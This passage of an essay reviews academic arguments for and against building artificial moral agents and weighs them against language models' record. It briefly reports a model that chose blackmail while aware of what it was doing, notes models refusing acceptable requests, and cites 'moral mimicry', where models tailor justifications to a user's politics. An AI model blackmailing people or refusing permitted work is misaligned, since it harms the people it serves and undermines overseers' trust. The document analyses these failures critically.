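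AI companies have mostly done the opposite of envelopment, by connecting general-purpose models to email, files and payment systems. But envelopment is still good advice. For example, an insurer that doubts its AI agent's judgment can stop it from paying or refusing large claims on its own.

### Preventing harm

Scheutz claimed that the only way to minimise harm was to build morally competent robots. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins responded that we have always made dangerous machines safer by changing their design or limiting their use. Lift doors have sensors, lawnmowers have guards, and people don't take chainsaws into nurseries. They added that ethics is about much more than safety, so anyone who only wants a safe robot should call it safe rather than moral.

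Formosa and Ryan describe three kinds of cases in which safety isn't enough. A robot that is merely safe won't push you into a river, but it also won't rescue you if you fall in. A robotic triage nurse with too little medicine has to decide whose safety comes first. A robot that considers only safety might press medicine on a patient who has the right to refuse it. Fossa imagines a robot that feeds a dying patient without hurting her, but keeps feeding her after she has decided to stop eating.

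Formosa and Ryan's favourite example, though, is a self-driving car that must hit either several people or one. Real accidents have often had more ordinary causes. In San Francisco in October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise. The car hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about six metres as it pulled over. It needed to detect that a person was underneath it, which is the kind of improvement van Wynsberghe and Robbins wanted. A theory of how to weigh one life against several would not have helped the pedestrian.

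Language models are better evidence for Formosa and Ryan's view. Suppose someone asks a model how much of a common painkiller would kill an adult. A nurse, a crime writer and a poisoner might all ask this in the same words, and there is no equivalent of a lawnmower guard that stops only the poisoner. The model's answer has to depend on the rest of the conversation and on the harm and good it might do. Making such a system safe therefore partly means giving it better judgment. *Diagnosing Moral Reasoning Acquisition in Language Models* (2025) describes getting models to understand ethics, so that they don't make harmful decisions, as a serious research problem for both universities and companies.

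That doesn't show that moral competence is the *only* way, as Scheutz claims. The model that recognised its action as blackmail and chose it anyway needed better values or less access to the company's email, and more skill at moral reasoning might not have stopped it.

### Public trust

Some machine ethicists hoped that people would trust robots more if the robots had moral principles. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins ask whether the public is supposed to trust the algorithm, its designer or the process that produced it. They follow the philosopher Annette Baier, who holds that we feel betrayed when someone we trust lets us down, but only disappointed when something we rely on does. On this view, people rely on machines rather than trust them. They also distinguish acceptance from acceptability, since the fact that most people accept being tracked by their phones doesn't make the tracking acceptable.

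Formosa and Ryan think people can trust machines, but they don't count that trust as a reason to build moral ones, because ethical principles can make a machine harder to predict. An ordinary bomb goes off unless it is faulty, while a weapon with ethical constraints might not go off if it detects a child. Winfield doubted that moral robots would increase trust and said nobody could know without field trials. He thought explanations would help more, and that an elderly woman, for example, should be able to ask her care robot why it just did something and get a plain answer.

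Public attitudes since then have been mixed. *Artificial Moral Agents*, a 2025 survey of the debate by Reiter, Norman and colleagues, cites research showing that people resist machines making moral decisions, partly because they think machines lack empathy. Yet *Beyond Ethical Alignment* (2025) reports that people credit language models with moral expertise and increasingly ask them for moral advice. These findings are compatible, since someone may welcome a machine's advice about her divorce and still object to a machine deciding custody of her children.

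Before 2021 the worry was that people would trust machines too little, but some people may now trust them too much. Any chatbot will answer Winfield's question immediately in plain language, but the answer may not describe what caused its behaviour. The distinction between acceptance and acceptability is useful here because millions of people asking a model for moral advice doesn't show that the advice is good.

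### Preventing immoral use

In the film *Robot & Frank*, a retired burglar persuades his care robot to help him steal. A robot with moral principles might have refused. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins object that it is often hard to say what counts as misuse, and that a robot that overrules people restricts their freedom. In one of their examples, a woman who has had a few drinks is trying to escape a violent partner, but her car detects alcohol on her breath and won't start. In another, an elderly person asks a robot for a fourth glass of wine.

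Formosa and Ryan reply that a car that can't consider the woman's reasons is no improvement on one that can. They say the robot should bring the wine, as a relative usually would. The philosopher Erica Neely calls misuse a "pretty bad reason" for building moral machines. She thinks the robot's response should depend on what it is for. If its owner has agreed to let it look after her health, it may have grounds to refuse. If it only serves as a second pair of hands, it should fetch the wine, just as a tool for reaching high shelves works regardless of what is on them.

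Language models now routinely refuse improper requests, but as van Wynsberghe and Robbins expected, they also refuse some acceptable ones. By OpenAI's own figures, GPT-4.5 failed to comply with many acceptable requests.

The drunk woman's case is also hard because the car would need to know whether her story was true, and good moral judgment isn't enough to establish that. Neither side stressed this problem; they discussed which principle the car should apply. A current language model could listen to her and immediately recognize that escaping an attack matters more than a rule about alcohol, but a drunk man who simply wanted to get home could tell the same story.

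Winfield raised a different danger, that someone could tamper with an ethical robot. He and Dieter Vanderelst made one competitive or aggressive by changing less than one line of its code. The robot's principles were in one place, so a hacker would know what to change. His warning still applies to language models. They have no such line, but anyone who can retrain an openly available model can remove many of its refusals.

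### Better moral reasoning than humans

The computer scientist James Gips wrote in 1994 that few people live as moral saints "but a robot could". The philosopher Eric Dietrich went further in 2001 and suggested that humans should leave the planet to better machines. The usual argument was that a machine would be impartial, unemotional, consistent and tireless.

Van Wynsberghe and Robbins reply that we can call a machine's reasoning better only if we have a standard of moral truth to judge it by. They add that emotions may be part of good judgment, and that people who leave moral decisions to machines may lose the skill of making them, which the philosopher Shannon Vallor calls moral deskilling. Formosa and Ryan answer that a driver in a sudden crash acts on instinct, whereas a car may have time to consider what matters, so it could do better whichever view of moral truth is correct. They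 take deskilling seriously but think it would be perverse to keep making worse decisions for the sake of practice.

Both sides mostly assumed that machines would at least be consistent. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins questioned only whether consistency was worth having when nobody knew the right answers in advance. The assumption has proved false for language models. *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a review of attempts to measure models' traits, reports that several studies found low moral consistency, and that scores on one well-known test of moral reasoning fall when testers change the language or wording. Making models more capable may not be enough to fix this. *Diagnosing Moral Reasoning Acquisition in Language Models* cites a 2024 finding that a model's performance and its moral consistency are independent.

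Some writers also hoped that machines would be free of human selfishness. In Poulsen and colleagues, Michael and Susan Leigh Anderson argue that evolution made people favour themselves and their own group, and that designers can leave this bias out. Rosas hoped for a machine with what Kant called a holy will, which does the right thing without temptation. Moor had similarly asked why robots couldn't be "more like angels than we are". These hopes assumed that designers would build a machine's motives from scratch. Developers of language models instead start with a vast amount of human writing, which includes plenty of selfishness and many stories about machines that fight to stay switched on. Further training can reduce bad behaviour a great deal, but it shapes a model that has already learned from this writing.

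Nobody yet knows whether moral deskilling will happen. Adam Poulsen compares the worry to Socrates' complaint that writing would make people forgetful, and says nobody has shown that Socrates was right. This is not very reassuring, since people in some societies without writing memorized very long poems, which few of us could do now. But Vallor's worry is now easy to study. Researchers could compare people who regularly ask a model what to do with people who don't, and see how well each group handles a new dilemma without a model.

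### Better understanding of morality

The last reason was that trying to build a moral machine would teach us about morality. Winfield quotes the physicist Richard Feynman: "what I cannot create, I do not understand". Van Wynsberghe and Robbins object that programming an ethical theory into a machine would not explain human morality, because people don't reason by applying theories and are influenced by emotion, evolution and irrelevant features of the situation. Formosa and Ryan reply with the example of MedEthEx, a medical adviser built by the Andersons. The Andersons say it used experts' judgments to find a principle of medical ethics that nobody had stated before.

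Language models show that developers can build a system that discusses almost any moral problem without being able to say which principles it uses. The earlier system MedEthEx could do very little, but it produced an explicit principle.

People have still learned from building these models, mainly because they had to test them. Philosophers must say which considerations a good answer would contain before they can mark a model's answer, and they must decide which details shouldn't change it before they can check its stability. So Formosa and Ryan were right that we could learn from the attempt, though so far we have learned more about how to recognise moral competence than about which moral principles are true.

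### The call for a moratorium

Van Wynsberghe and Robbins rejected every reason given for building artificial moral agents and called for a moratorium on selling robots "claiming to have ethical reasoning skills". The moratorium would protect the public from such machines while letting academics continue to study them.

Winfield called the proposed ban premature because nobody had begun to develop such robots commercially and the only examples were simple laboratory prototypes. If they ever became practical, he wanted a public consultation, then stricter oversight than for other robots. Formosa and Ryan thought the dangers justified caution in particular settings, such as weapons and the care of young children, but not a general ban. One could also object that a ban takes a choice away from informed buyers, when a rule against misleading labels would protect the rest.

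Winfield was right about 2019, but four years later the public was using language models on a huge scale. This is an example of Collingridge's dilemma, with very little time between "too early" and "too late". No government adopted the moratorium.

A ban on products claimed to have ethical reasoning skills might not have achieved much anyway, because OpenAI could sell ChatGPT as a general assistant without making that claim. A broader ban, on any product that actually has such skills, could have made things worse. A company could then have sold a model that helps everyone who asks about poisons, but not one that considers whether its answer could lead to someone's death. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins would presumably call the more careful model safe rather than moral, but it is safe only because it can distinguish a worried parent from someone planning a murder.

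A better version of their proposal would bar companies from selling a system that makes moral decisions until they had shown it was fit for the job. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins came close to this when they put the burden of proof on those who wanted to build moral machines. Governments mostly did not require such proof, so we can't say how well the rule would have worked. The academic dispute is also unsettled. Of ten papers from 2017 to 2024 that Reiter and colleagues examined, one supports developing artificial moral agents, two oppose it and seven take no side.

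### Moor's expectations

Moor wrote in 2009 that a sophisticated explicit ethical agent, one that identifies and weighs ethical considerations in varied situations, was still "futuristic" and existed only in fiction. This was true then, and Winfield could still say much the same ten years later. If an agent only has to behave as though it had principles, as Moor once allowed, then language models made his statement out of date in the early 2020s. His forecast was not wrong, because he didn't say when such agents would arrive, but without a date it also gave nobody a reason to hurry.

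Moor thought the most serious objection to robot ethics was that computers lacked common sense. To deal fairly with a flooded kitchen, an agent has to know that wet floorboards rot, that people need somewhere to cook and that someone who has just been bereaved may not answer letters. Programmers on a project called Cyc had been entering everyday facts like these by hand since 1984, and there was always more to enter. Moor was right about the obstacle but less accurate about the solution. He suggested that the best method might be old-fashioned AI with a large script written by programmers, though he mentioned neural networks as an alternative. Language models picked up much of this knowledge by learning to predict text. They also have roughly the store of information about human needs and their signs that he proposed as a substitute for empathy. But a model that knows a great deal about ordinary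 life may still let an irrelevant detail change its decision.

Moor's proposal to judge a robot mainly by its justifications has held up worst. He thought that if a robot justified its decisions in some area at least as persuasively as good human decision-makers do, we could conclude that it was competent in that area.

Suppose a panel reads the claims agent's justifications and passes the agent because 90 per cent of them are as good as an experienced clerk's. A tester then adds a line to each file about the manager's politics. The agent pays 60 out of 100 doubtful claims when the manager is described as a conservative, and 85 of the same 100 when she is described as a socialist. At least 25 claimants have won or lost because of the manager's politics. But the panel reads one justification at a time, and each is still persuasive, so the agent passes again.

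The numbers are invented, but the problem they illustrate is real. *Large Language Model Psychometrics* describes a 2023 study by Simmons, who found that models fit their moral justifications to whatever political identity the prompt suggests. Simmons called this "moral mimicry". Freire and colleagues also point out that people's moral decisions affect their own lives, while a model's don't affect the model. Someone who justifies a harsh rule to her neighbours, for example, may have to live under it herself.

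Moor's test made more sense for a program like the Andersons' EthEl, which could cite the principle it had actually used. *Black Box Deployed* (2025) argues more broadly that older criteria for artificial moral agents are obsolete in practice for language models, because they were designed for systems whose workings people could inspect. Moor's test is outdated for the same reason, though justifications are still useful evidence, but only alongside tests that vary the facts.

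### Which kinds of result lasted

| Kind of result | Example | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Conceptual distinction | Being in a moral situation is not the same as having a moral role | Lasted |
| Conceptual distinction | A machine can be competent to decide and still be the wrong one to decide | Lasted |
| Conditional conclusion | If AI can learn about any subject and act freely, it will need moral reasoning | Lasted, and the condition has largely come true |
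| Conditional conclusion | If nobody can define ethics in computational form, nobody can build a machine that makes moral judgments | Refuted by machines that learn from examples |
| Forecast | Moral machines for single tasks will come first, and general ones much later | Overturned |
| Forecast | Machines will be consistent moral reasoners | Overturned |
| Recommendation | Stop selling robots that claim to reason ethically | Ignored |
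| Recommendation | Don't let machines act alone where ethicists disagree | Mostly ignored |

Conceptual distinctions lasted best because most of them don't depend on how a machine works. Moor observed that you might reasonably want to choose your own dinner even if a robot were perfectly competent to choose it for you. That holds whether the robot runs on written rules, a language model or something nobody has invented. Distinctions that rest on a particular design are less durable. Formosa and Ryan separate artificial moral agents from merely safe machines partly by whether a machine uses ethical categories in its internal programming, which was easy to check in EthEl but is very hard to check in a language model.

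Conditional conclusions held up better when there was a stated reason why the conclusion followed from the condition. Rosas explained why fixed rules would no longer be enough as a machine's knowledge grew, so his conclusion held even though he was wrong about the kind of machine. The claim about defining ethics had no such support. Formosa and Ryan pointed out at the time that nobody could write down how to play Go like an expert either, yet machines had learned to do it.

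Forecasts did badly on both sides. Formosa and Ryan thought a simple moral machine for one task, such as driving, was already possible, while general-purpose ones were further off. But a general language model could discuss the ethics of driving, medicine and war before most people had ridden in a driverless car. Big Questions Online's *Can Machines Become Moral?* (2016) sensibly warned against betting that computers would never do something. It also suggested that denials of machine emotion might look silly within a few years, but a decade later nobody knows whether any machine feels anything.

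The sceptics' timing was worse. Sison and Redín published *A neo-aristotelian perspective on the need for artificial moral agents (AMAs)* in September 2021, 14 months before ChatGPT came out. They observed that people had been calling such agents imminent since the mid-2000s and that none had appeared. They argued that existing machines could not be moral agents because each worked in a limited domain, such as chess, whereas moral agency covers every part of life.

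Language models made one of Sison and Redín's premises outdated but did not refute their conclusion. Sison and Redín also argue, following Aristotle, that a moral agent must choose its own ends, and that a good action makes the agent better, unlike a good move in chess. Being able to talk about everything does not mean that a machine has chosen its own ends. Whether language models defeat the older arguments depends on which premises the models affect.

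Recommendations had the least influence, partly because they went to the wrong people. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins ended by telling machine ethicists that "the ball is in your court". But the companies that built language models were mostly trying to make a useful product, and they didn't need to persuade ethicists before selling it. The Andersons advised that machines should not act alone where ethicists disagree, but this had no force unless a company or a regulator adopted it.

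Some of this advice is still usable. For example, an insurance regulator could require AI claims agents to work as Corti does. The agent would flag a doubtful claim and draft a letter, and a named person would decide whether to send it.
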